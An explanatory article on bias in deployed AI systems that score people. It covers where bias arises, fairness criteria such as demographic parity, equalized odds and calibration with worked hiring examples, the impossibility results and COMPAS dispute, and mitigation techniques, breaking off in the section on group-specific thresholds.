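# Bias mitigation in deployed AI systems: where fairness interventions help, where they conflict and how they are audited

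## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to be biased?

Bias in an AI system is a consistent tendency to treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Employers use AI to screen job applicants, hospitals to rank patients for extra care, lenders to price loans and police forces to match faces. One system may handle millions of cases, so even a slight bias can deny many people a job or a loan. Bias mitigation, or a fairness intervention, is a change to a system's data, training, thresholds, outputs or use that is intended to reduce the unequal treatment. It usually aims to help a protected group, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, sex, caste or religion, that is legally or morally suspect as a basis for discrimination.

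Hashky and Ragan (2026), in *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, reviewed 100 papers on reducing bias and defined it as "systematic and unfair deviations" in data or outcomes that put particular people or groups at a disadvantage. "Systematic" rules out random error. "Unfair" is harder to define because it presupposes a standard of fairness, and there are several competing standards. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, distinguish statistical bias from societal bias. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, for instance because some people are missing from the records. Societal bias is a mismatch between the world as it is and the world as it should be, so even perfectly accurate records will contain it. Better measurement can correct statistical bias but not societal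 bias, which may have no technical fix.

### From records to a decision

The hiring-software vendor pymetrics is an unusually well-documented example of such a system. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game records of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 became "recommend" and scores below it "do not recommend", though some clients saw finer grades. The employer then decided whom to interview. The average position drew 2,404 applications,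 too many for anyone to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. That was the result for 41.8% of applications.

Most systems that sort people have the same parts: records, an outcome that the model learns to predict, a score, a threshold, and a person or rule that acts on the result. An employer wants to know who would do the job well, but the outcome the pymetrics models learned to predict was whose gameplay resembles that of people already doing it. If past hiring favoured one group, the training examples will favour it too, and the vendor has to correct for that, as pymetrics tries to do.

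### Where bias gets in

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, tell a story about two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects many more pictures of women, and the detector improves because its problem was too few examples. Her colleague has a model that rates few women as suitable job candidates. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes, because the model learned from human raters who marked women down and the new ratings come from the same source. Both cases involve "biased data", but knowing that isn't enough to decide how to fix either model.

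The simpler fault is having too few examples of a group in the training data. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it did worse on pictures from Pakistan or India in categories such as "bridegroom". A representative sample does not always help, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up 5% of the sample, which may still be too little to learn from. Past decisions can also leave gaps in the records. A lender, for example, has no repayment data for the applicants it turned away.

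A bad stand-in for the outcome is harder to spot, since the model may predict the stand-in very well. Police data record arrests, which depend on where officers patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Credit files record bank loans, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels, so the files understate how reliably their members repay. A widely used American health-care algorithm was meant to find medical need but predicted patients' costs.

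Makers often leave race or sex out of a model, but the model can still be biased because other inputs can jointly predict the missing trait, as *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains. An input that carries information about a protected trait without naming it, such as a surname or postcode, is called a proxy. For example, until September 2017 the student lender Earnest used a refinancing model that took into account the average default rate at the applicant's college, which did not depend on the applicant's own financial record. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement document, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

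Other allegations in the Earnest case concern the rules and human decisions around the model. A fixed rule rejected applicants without at least a green card before the company assessed their ability to repay. Until 2018, staff could override the model's recommendations on approval and price, with no written policy on when to do so. Earnest also designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate decisions from the refinancing product, a practice that can carry past judgement calls into a new model's training data. Earnest denies the allegations and paid $2.5 million to settle them.

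Even with good records and a sensible outcome to predict, a single model may work poorly for some groups. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex, so a single model can misjudge patients from every group. Testing may not reveal the problem. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face-analysis test sets, so a product could fail on most of them and still score well overall.

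The threshold for reporting a match can decide how much a flaw in the software matters. British police compare suspects' pictures with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, using software that the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested for the Home Office. The technology news site DIGIT reports false positive identification rates of 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. This rate measures how often a search returns somebody when the right person is not in the database. The gaps arose in what the testers called a "limited set of circumstances". Raising the threshold makes the same software return fewer false matches, but also fewer leads. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, the magazine DESIblitz reports. Forces then complained that they were getting fewer potential suspects and got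 the decision reversed, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

Finally, somebody acts on the output, perhaps for a purpose its makers never tested. A judge, for example, may use a tool that predicts reoffending to help set the length of a sentence. Companies often count on human reviewers to catch a model's mistakes, but there is some evidence that reviewers pass them on. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened candidates for 16 occupations with advice from simulated AI models that had racial preferences. Participants largely followed the advice unless the bias was obvious, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Even when the bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than the advice, the trade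 publication HR Dive notes. The participants were online volunteers choosing among invented candidates, so the effect could be larger or smaller among working recruiters.

### Lost opportunities and demeaning output

In most of these cases, somebody loses a job, a loan or care, or bears more than their share of the errors, which researchers call allocative harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) finds it in research on housing, employment, social services, finance, education and health care. Search engines, image generators and chatbots often don't allocate jobs, loans or care, so the concern with them is more often representational harm, which is output that stereotypes or demeans a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) mentions image searches for "doctor" that returned mostly men, and searches for "Black girls" that returned pornographic sites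 when searches for "white girls" did not.

One output can cause both allocative and representational harm. Suresh and Guttag describe a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often when someone looks up an African American name. A lender who sees the advertisement might refuse the person a loan, and even if no lender sees it, the stereotype still reaches everyone who searches the name. *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) shows mathematically how stereotyping can lead to allocative harm later in a machine-learning system.

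An AI system that reflects the world accurately can still be open to a charge of stereotyping. In 2018, women held 5% of chief executive posts at Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that matched this figure would show 5% women. Google changed its results to show more women. Data alone could not settle whether to do this, because the decision depended on what the pictures ought to convey.

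A language model can also be biased by performing worse for some groups than for others without good reason. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) calls the absence of this bias capability fairness. For example, a chatbot that answers medical questions correctly in English but badly in Hindi is less useful to people who ask in Hindi, even if it never insults them or refuses to answer.

### Measuring unequal treatment: an example

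Formal definitions of fairness deal mostly with allocation, where one can count who got what. Suppose a hiring tool screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. The share of applicants who are qualified, called the base rate, is 50% in A and 20% in B. The tool recommends 50 people from A, of whom 40 are qualified, and 20 from B, of whom 16 are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
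| Recommended, qualified | 40 | 16 |
| Recommended, unqualified | 10 | 4 |
| Not recommended, qualified | 10 | 4 |
| Not recommended, unqualified | 40 | 76 |
| Selection rate: share of all applicants whom the tool recommends | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| True positive rate: share of the qualified whom it recommends | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate: share of the unqualified whom it recommends | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |
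| Precision: share of the recommended who are qualified | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |

Is the tool biased against B? In the formulas, D = 1 means that the tool recommends someone, Y = 1 means that the person is qualified, and P(D = 1 | A) is the probability that the tool recommends a member of A.

**Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

The tool fails this criterion because it recommends 50% of people from A and 20% from B. Auditors often divide one rate by the other, which here gives an impact ratio of 0.4, half the 0.8 below which an American rule of thumb calls for scrutiny. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to the criterion. First, an employer could meet it by choosing carefully in A and carelessly in B, as long as the percentages match. Second, a tool that makes no mistakes can fail it. In this example, such a tool would recommend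 50 people from A and 20 from B, and so fail by the same margin.

**Equal opportunity**, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal true positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B)

The tool passes. A qualified applicant has an 80% chance of a recommendation in either group.

**Equalized odds**, from the same paper, adds the same demand for unqualified people, so that false positive rates must match as well:

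P(D = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The tool fails here because an unqualified applicant from group A has a 20% chance of passing, while one from group B has a 5% chance. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, so the gap favours A. In a police face search, a false positive may lead to a visit from an officer, so the same gap would count against A.

**Predictive parity** requires equal precision:

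P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B)

The tool meets this criterion because four in five of its recommendations are correct in both groups. Mitchell and colleagues observe that criteria of this kind reflect the perspective of the decision-maker, who knows the recommendation but not yet whether it is correct, while equal opportunity and equalized odds are closer to the perspective of the people being assessed.

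**Calibration** concerns the score S behind the recommendation. People with the same score should turn out to be qualified equally often, whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B), for every score s

The table doesn't show whether the tool is calibrated, because that depends on people's individual scores. Suppose everyone the tool recommends scored 0.8. Below the threshold in A, suppose 25 people scored 0.4, including all 10 of the qualified people the tool missed, and the other 25 scored 0. In B, suppose 10 people scored 0.4, including the 4 qualified people it missed, and 70 scored 0. Each score then means the same thing in both groups (80%, 40% or 0% qualified), so the tool is calibrated. If everyone below the threshold scored 0.1 instead, that score would go with a 20% chance of being qualified in A and 5% in B. The tool would then not be calibrated, although every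 number in the table would be the same. Calibration also doesn't guarantee predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibrated scores can still give unequal precision at a particular threshold, because the groups' scores may be spread differently above it.

All of these criteria except demographic parity depend on the "qualified" label being accurate. Suppose the label came from managers' ratings that overlooked 10 capable people in B, none of whom the tool recommended. B then has 30 qualified applicants, and its true positive rate is 16/30, or 53%. The tool appeared to satisfy equal opportunity but actually falls far short, and an auditor working from the managers' ratings could not tell. Some people prefer demographic parity despite its faults partly because it needs no measure of merit.

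So the tool meets two criteria and fails two, and one is undecided. Chouldechova proved that a tool that makes mistakes cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates while the base rates differ, so no adjustment could make it meet all five.

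## Why can the main fairness criteria not all be met at once?

The hiring tool in the example has equal precision and equal true positive rates in both groups, yet an unqualified applicant is four times as likely to get a recommendation in group A as in group B. This gap follows arithmetically from the difference in base rates, so it can arise without anyone designing it.

Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. The group has pN qualified people, and the tool makes TPR × pN correct recommendations, where TPR is the true positive rate. At 80% precision, every four correct recommendations come with one wrong one. In general, each correct recommendation comes with (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong recommendations by the (1 − p)N unqualified people gives the false positive rate (FPR):

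FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × TPR

This is the identity behind Chouldechova's proof. For the two groups it gives:

Group A: (0.5/0.5) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 20%

Group B: (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 5%

Only the first factor, the number of qualified people per unqualified person, differs between the groups. It is 1 in A and 1/4 in B. To equalise the false positive rates, the vendor would have to give up one of the other equalities. For instance, the tool could recommend 16 of B's 80 unqualified applicants instead of 4. This would raise B's false positive rate to 20% but lower its precision to 16/32, or 50%.

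The conflict disappears if both groups have the same base rate. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that it also disappears if the tool never recommends an unqualified person, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups. Such a tool may still miss qualified people, so the conflict comes from wrong recommendations, not from every kind of mistake.

Adding demographic parity makes the criteria harder to meet together. Suppose the employer wants 50 recommendations from each group. B has only 20 qualified applicants, so precision for B can't exceed 20/50, or 40%. The employer could instead cut A's recommendations to 20, but the tool would then miss at least 30 of A's 50 qualified applicants.

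### The same conflict in scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, using three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 40% of the people who score 0.4 are qualified. The average score of qualified people must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of unqualified people. The two conditions on averages adapt equalized odds from recommendations to scores. Scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

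The example shows how the proof works. With calibrated scores, the total score in a group equals the number of qualified people in it (ten people who score 0.4 add 4 to the total, and four of them are qualified). Let x be the average score of unqualified people and y that of qualified people. Then 50x + 50y = 50 in group A, and 80x + 20y = 20 in group B. If x and y are the same in both groups, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many other solutions.

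The calibrated scores suggested earlier for the example break one of the conditions. Qualified people average 0.72 in both groups, but unqualified people average 0.28 in A and 0.07 in B. A better training method would not fix this, because the proof applies to scores from any source, including a panel of human interviewers.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) note in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers studying educational and employment tests had already found incompatible definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s. A dispute over a tool used in American courts later revived interest in the subject.

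### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The newsroom ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police arrested the same people again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Its counts give these rates:

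| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the third and fourth rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score. The vendor, Northpointe, looked at precision. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company, now called equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the charge and argues that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity. ProPublica's own figures for precision, 63% and 59%, are close.

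ProPublica and Northpointe both had their arithmetic right. If COMPAS had the same precision and true positive rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the identity would put the white false positive rate at about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. Northpointe could not have removed that gap without giving up the equality it based its defence on. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a higher cut-off, so the gap was not due to ProPublica's choice of cut-off, which some critics thought too low.

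*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that an error in assembling the two-year dataset inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects precision but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A more serious problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes, so part of the difference in base rates may come from policing, and the precision figures may also be inaccurate.

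### Meeting the criteria approximately

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few auditors would demand. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed precision and both error rates to each differ by up to five percentage points between groups. They found many combinations of rates within these limits, provided the base rates were less than 20 points apart, and report that base-rate gaps of 10 to 15 points are common in practice.

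They also looked for fair selections in five real datasets, allowing 30% of the people selected to be errors. Among Taiwanese borrowers, 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, and fair selections existed at every size. None existed for a Ukrainian school-leaving exam in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. There were also none for the Ukrainian-language exam, where the base rates for the sexes differed by only 6 points but were both low. The search used the true outcomes, which a deployed tool doesn't have, so it shows that fair selections often exist but not whether a model trained on past records would find them.

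Kleinberg and colleagues had proved an approximate theorem: as the permitted differences shrink towards zero, the case must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction. The two results are compatible because five points is some way from zero. The hiring example fits both. Its base rates are 30 points apart, and its false positive rates of 20% and 5% fail a five-point test. A better tool, with 93% precision and an 80% true positive rate in both groups, would have false positive rates of 6% and 1.5% and would pass.

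Whether that counts as success depends on whether one measures the gap in percentage points or as a ratio. An unqualified person in A is still four times as likely to get through, and the identity shows that this ratio stays at four as long as precision and true positive rates are equal across the groups and there are any false positives. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) measures disparity by ratios partly because they remain meaningful when events are rare. A tolerance set in percentage points can miss a large relative disparity. For example, the reported false positive rates of the British police face-matching software would pass a five-point test, although the rate for Asian subjects is a hundred times the rate for white subjects.

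### Are unequal error rates unfair?

Another reply to the theorems is that some of the criteria were never good measures of fairness, so little is lost when a system fails them. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make this case against equal error rates in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Suppose a judge detains everyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending, whatever their race. In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. With a larger share of Black defendants above the threshold, a larger share of those who would not have reoffended is above it too, so false positive rates are unequal even though the judge applied one standard to everybody. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Fairness depends on how the judge treats people at the threshold, but error rates also reflect how many people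 are far from it.

Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that, to equalise the false positive rates here with the least loss, the judge would need thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (Their text prints the two figures the other way round, but their argument requires this order.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would then go to jail, while a Black defendant with a 30% risk would go free. The higher threshold could also harm Black communities, since people who commit violent crimes mostly know their victims. Corbett-Davies and Goel also equalised the rates by making the predictions for Black defendants less accurate. They merged high-risk and low-risk people into groups with the same average score, and the rates matched once the scores were barely better than chance.

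Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. But the argument for a single threshold is only as good as the risk estimates, and calibrated estimates can still be poor. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone. If Black and white applicants in the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn down creditworthy Black applicants because they live in poorer areas.

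Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further with a thought experiment. Each person randomly receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins marked 0.75 and 8 have coins marked 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins marked 0.6 and 10 have coins marked 0.4. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. If the coins land in line with their labels, each room has 10 heads out of 20, so the base rates are equal. Yet rooms A and B have false positive rates of 30% and 40%, precision of 75% and 60%, and selection rates of 60% and 50%. The algorithm satisfies calibration but violates the other ten criteria Hedden considers. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness, since the algorithm plainly treats nobody unfairly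 because of their room.

Because the base rates are equal in Hedden's coin example, giving everyone a score of 0.5 would satisfy Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions, but it would mean ignoring the coins' labels. This is a strong point for Hedden, though it is less clear how far the example carries over to people. In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that a coin's label is a fact about that coin, while a defendant's risk score comes from the records of other people who resemble the defendant. They argue that judging someone this way goes against a right to be treated as an individual, and that equal error rates may be part of what makes the practice acceptable. Their argument defends the criteria against Hedden's counterexample but does not prove that any of them is required. Hedden also accepts that a violation can be evidence of unfairness, which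 is how many auditors would use it anyway.

Whether fairness requires calibration is also disputed. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that it may be required in one setting and not in another, so a single example can't settle the question for all settings. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a test for decisions rather than predictions. It requires that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. If being qualified justifies getting an interview, the test points to equal opportunity. In a lottery for school places, where nothing about the children justifies a difference, it would point to demographic parity.

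### Individuals and subgroups

All the criteria so far compare averages across groups, so a system can meet them and still treat individuals oddly. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, given a measure of similarity suited to the task. Kleinberg and colleagues credit the idea to Dwork and colleagues. It can conflict directly with demographic parity. To reach 50 recommendations in group B, the hiring tool would have to recommend the 20 people who scored 0.8, the 10 who scored 0.4 and 20 of those who scored 0. In group A, it would recommend only people who scored 0.8 and turn away 25 who scored 0.4.

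That looks unfair if the scores are the right measure of similarity. But if the scores come from managers who underrate people in B, a 0.4 in B may reflect the same ability as a 0.8 in A, and treating equal scores equally is unfair. People who adopt individual fairness therefore still have to argue about which measure to use.

Checks on broad groups can also miss unequal treatment of the smaller groups inside them. Suppose a tool assesses equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. It recommends 80% of the Black women and white men, but 20% of the Black men and white women. The selection rate is 50% for women, for men, for Black applicants and for white applicants, so separate checks by sex and by race find no disparity. Matsui Smola and Smola cite Kearns and colleagues (2018) for the general point that an audit of a few subgroups can miss unfairness to others.

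COMPAS scores are roughly calibrated by race but not by sex, which is a real fault. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that in Broward County, women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Northpointe sells a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

Checking more subgroups can make the conflict worse. A group's base rate always lies between those of its subgroups, so splitting groups either widens the largest gap in base rates or leaves it the same. Bell and colleagues conclude that fewer models will then satisfy several criteria at once. The number of subgroups also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 of them, many with too few people to measure.

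Adding more criteria does not help either. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that no finite list can certify fairness, even when base rates are equal. Each criterion requires the two groups to have the same average for some quantity. If the groups' data differ at all, they can match on every quantity in the list and still differ on another. This result is weaker than it sounds because any difference in the data counts as potential unfairness. Hedden's two rooms differ in their data, yet nobody in them has cause to complain, so someone still has to decide which differences matter.

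### What each kind of error costs

One way to decide is to consider how much harm the errors cause and who bears it. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the best threshold from the harms and benefits of each result. In the simplest case, correct decisions cause no harm, a false positive causes an amount of harm F, and missing someone who has the outcome causes an amount M. The best rule is then to select everyone whose probability of having the outcome is at least F/(F + M).

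If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the hiring tool recommends only the people who scored 0.8. If overlooking a qualified applicant is twice as bad as wasting an interview, the threshold falls to one third, and the tool also recommends the people who scored 0.4. It then recommends 75 people from A and 30 from B, including every qualified applicant in both groups. Precision is again equal, at two thirds, but the false positive rates rise to 50% in A and 12.5% in B, so the gap between them widens from 15 to 37.5 percentage points.

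In hiring, that gap may be tolerable because the employer pays for the extra interviews. But if the outcome is reoffending and selection means jail, then with the same numbers, half of A's members who would not reoffend would be jailed, compared with one in eight of B's. Chouldechova analyzes a simple sentencing rule under which a high-risk label brings a longer sentence. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in sentence between groups is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label added 12 months, ProPublica's figures would mean that among defendants who don't reoffend, Black defendants' sentences would be about 2.6 months longer, on average, than white defendants'.

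When selection brings a penalty, there is a good case for watching false positive rates, despite their statistical faults. When it brings help, such as tutoring or medical care, the people the system misses have the most to lose, so equal opportunity is the more natural test. Loans fall somewhere in between, because borrowers who default pay fees and lose future credit. Precision therefore matters to the people selected as well as to the lender.

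The consequences of a decision may also differ between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a lender might set different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, or that detention might do more social damage in one community than in another. Even within a single use, people disagree widely about how bad each kind of error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. By the formula above, a judge who accepted the lowest estimate would detain people whose risk of reoffending was at least 28%, while one who accepted a ratio of 15 would use a threshold of about 6%.

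## Which methods reduce bias in systems that score or classify people?

A developer who has chosen a fairness criterion can try to meet it in many ways. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects 341 publications on methods that change the training data, the training itself or the finished model's outputs. A developer can also change which outcome the model predicts, or train many models and keep the one with the least unequal results.

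### Deleting the protected trait

Removing race or sex from the data sometimes reduces bias, but it can leave large gaps between groups. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) compared models trained with and without the protected trait on four datasets. On US census records, the models predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men's and women's selection rates was 16.5 percentage points with sex in the data and 16.7 without it. The gap between groups also changed little on German credit records (11.1 to 9.3 points) and American crime statistics (40.1 to 38.1). On Dutch census records it fell by about half, from 34.9 to 17.9 points.

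The usual reason is proxies. A simulation in Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, shows that deleting the trait can also make the problem harder to fix. In hiring terms, applicants have a hidden ability that is one point higher, on average, in one group. The model sees each applicant's group r (0 or 1) and a test score u, which measures ability imperfectly, and it predicts success. An ordinary model learns to add up roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. Without r it has to rely on u, and the group with r = 1 still does better because its test scores are higher. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model for demographic parity, it learned roughly 0.6u − 0.6r. It was subtracting the average group difference from the test score, which it could do only because it had r. (Whether it should is another matter, since the difference in ability is real in this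 simulation.)

A developer can also delete the proxies. Kamiran and Calders removed the inputs most closely correlated with sex, one after another. This narrowed the gap but also reduced accuracy, and almost all of their other methods gave a better trade-off between the two.

### Changing the training data

One of those methods, reweighing, keeps every record but makes some count more than others during training. Each record gets the weight

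weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and outcome if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the actual share. In the hiring example, half of the 200 applicants are in each group and 70 of them, or 35%, are qualified:

| | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 50 | 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.25 = 0.70 | 35 |
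| A, unqualified | 50 | 0.5 × 0.65 / 0.25 = 1.30 | 65 |
| B, qualified | 20 | 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.10 = 1.75 | 35 |
| B, unqualified | 80 | 0.5 × 0.65 / 0.40 = 0.8125 | 65 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 35%. A mistake about a qualified person in B counts 2.5 times as much as one about a qualified person in A, so training favours models that recognise qualified people in B.

For learning algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders got the same balance by copying some records and dropping others. The version that worked best chose records near the borderline between the two outcomes. On the US census data, that version cut the gap in selection rates from 16.5 to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. They also tried changing the labels. In the hiring example, that would mean marking the 15 most promising unqualified people in B as qualified and the 15 least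 promising qualified people in A as unqualified, which again leaves 35 people labeled qualified in each group.

All of these methods are designed to remove the difference in base rates. That makes sense if biased decisions produced the difference, but if group B really does have fewer qualified applicants, the altered data misrepresent the applicants.

Reweighing also does not correct wrong labels. In the earlier case, managers' ratings overlooked 10 capable people in B. Reweighing still counts those 10 as unqualified, with a weight of 0.8125 each, and gives extra weight to the 20 people the managers recognised. If the overlooked people have different backgrounds from the recognised ones, the model will keep rejecting applicants like them. Changing labels might correct a few of these errors, but a model trained on the same ratings ranks the candidates for relabelling.

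Biased labels also make it hard to judge how much accuracy these methods lose. Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy on unaltered test records, so correcting a past injustice would count as an error. They accept that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process.

### Changing the training

Reweighing sets the weights once, before anyone has seen what the model does with them. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, adjust the weights repeatedly, according to how unequal the model's decisions turn out to be. Formally, they look for the most accurate model whose gaps between groups stay within a chosen tolerance, which is a constrained optimisation problem. For demographic parity in the hiring example, the method runs as follows:

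1. Train an ordinary model, for which every mistake costs 1.
2. Measure its selection rates, here 50% in A and 20% in B.
3. Add a surcharge, say 0.2, to the cost of recommending anyone from A, and take 0.2 off the cost of recommending anyone from B. Rejecting a qualified person from A still costs 1, but recommending that person now costs 0.2 instead of nothing, so the right decision saves only 0.8. That becomes the record's weight. The same calculation gives 1.2 for unqualified people in A, 1.2 for qualified people in B and 0.8 for unqualified people in B.
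4. Retrain with these weights and measure again. Raise the surcharge if the gap is still too wide and lower it if the correction has gone too far.
5. Stop when further changes would bring almost no improvement. The final system keeps the models from all the rounds and picks one of them at random for each applicant.

If the model's probabilities are accurate and its inputs include each applicant's group, a surcharge of 0.2 has the same effect as raising group A's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowering group B's to 0.4. If group isn't an input, the model can only treat the groups differently through proxies.

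To enforce equalized odds, the method applies separate penalties for qualified and unqualified people. It can't enforce predictive parity or calibration, because these criteria compare people who received the same output from the model, and those outputs change in every round. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups, since a gap measured on few people is uncertain.

Because the last step involves a random choice, two applicants with identical records may get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a grid of surcharges and keeps a single model. This works well for two groups, but with four groups the grid would need three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which takes too much computing. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigation methods, warns that with the grid version the gap between two groups can be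 up to twice the tolerance that the user sets.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the main version of their method on data about income, reoffending, bar exams and Dutch occupations. It generally matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and group-specific thresholds. Reweighing gave accurate models but often left a substantial gap between groups. The method can run without access to the protected trait at decision time, but all the tested models had that access, so the tests don't show how well the method works without it.

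Adversarial training pursues the same goal with two models. One, the predictor, makes the predictions. The other, the adversary, tries to work out each person's group from them. In each round of Zhang and colleagues' version:

1. The predictor gives each person in a batch of records a score.
2. The adversary guesses each person's group. For demographic parity it sees only the score. For equalized odds it also sees the true outcome, so it gains only if the score reveals something about the group that the outcome doesn't.
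3. Training adjusts the adversary to guess better.
4. Training adjusts the predictor to predict better and to make the adversary's guesses worse.

The last step uses the gradients of the two models' errors, which show how each error would change with the predictor's internal settings W. If L_P is the predictor's error and L_A the adversary's, the predictor's settings move against

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

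The first term improves the predictions. The second removes the part of the first that lies along the adversary's gradient, because that part could help the adversary. The third increases the adversary's error, with a strength, α, that the developer chooses. If even the best possible adversary can't predict group membership better than a guess based on the groups' sizes, the scores satisfy demographic parity.

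On the US census data, Zhang and colleagues came within 1% of equalized odds. They also proved that the method meets the chosen criterion if training converges, but the proof requires conditions that they acknowledge most neural networks do not meet. The method is attractive mainly because it works with any model trained by gradients, including models for text, and with continuous traits such as age.

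### Changing the thresholds

A developer can also keep the model unchanged and set a different threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. For equal opportunity, the developer uses data on people whose outcomes are known to calculate each group's true positive rate at every possible threshold, then chooses the pair of thresholds that gives both groups the same rate with the fewest errors. If scores vary smoothly, one fixed threshold per group is enough.

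Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because each group has one threshold but two rates to match. The hiring tool recommends everyone who scored 0.8, which gives a true positive rate of 80% in both groups but false positive rates of 20% in A and 5% in B. Lowering B's threshold to 0.4 would raise its false positive rate to only 12.5% while raising its true positive rate to 100%, so no threshold for B matches both of A's rates.

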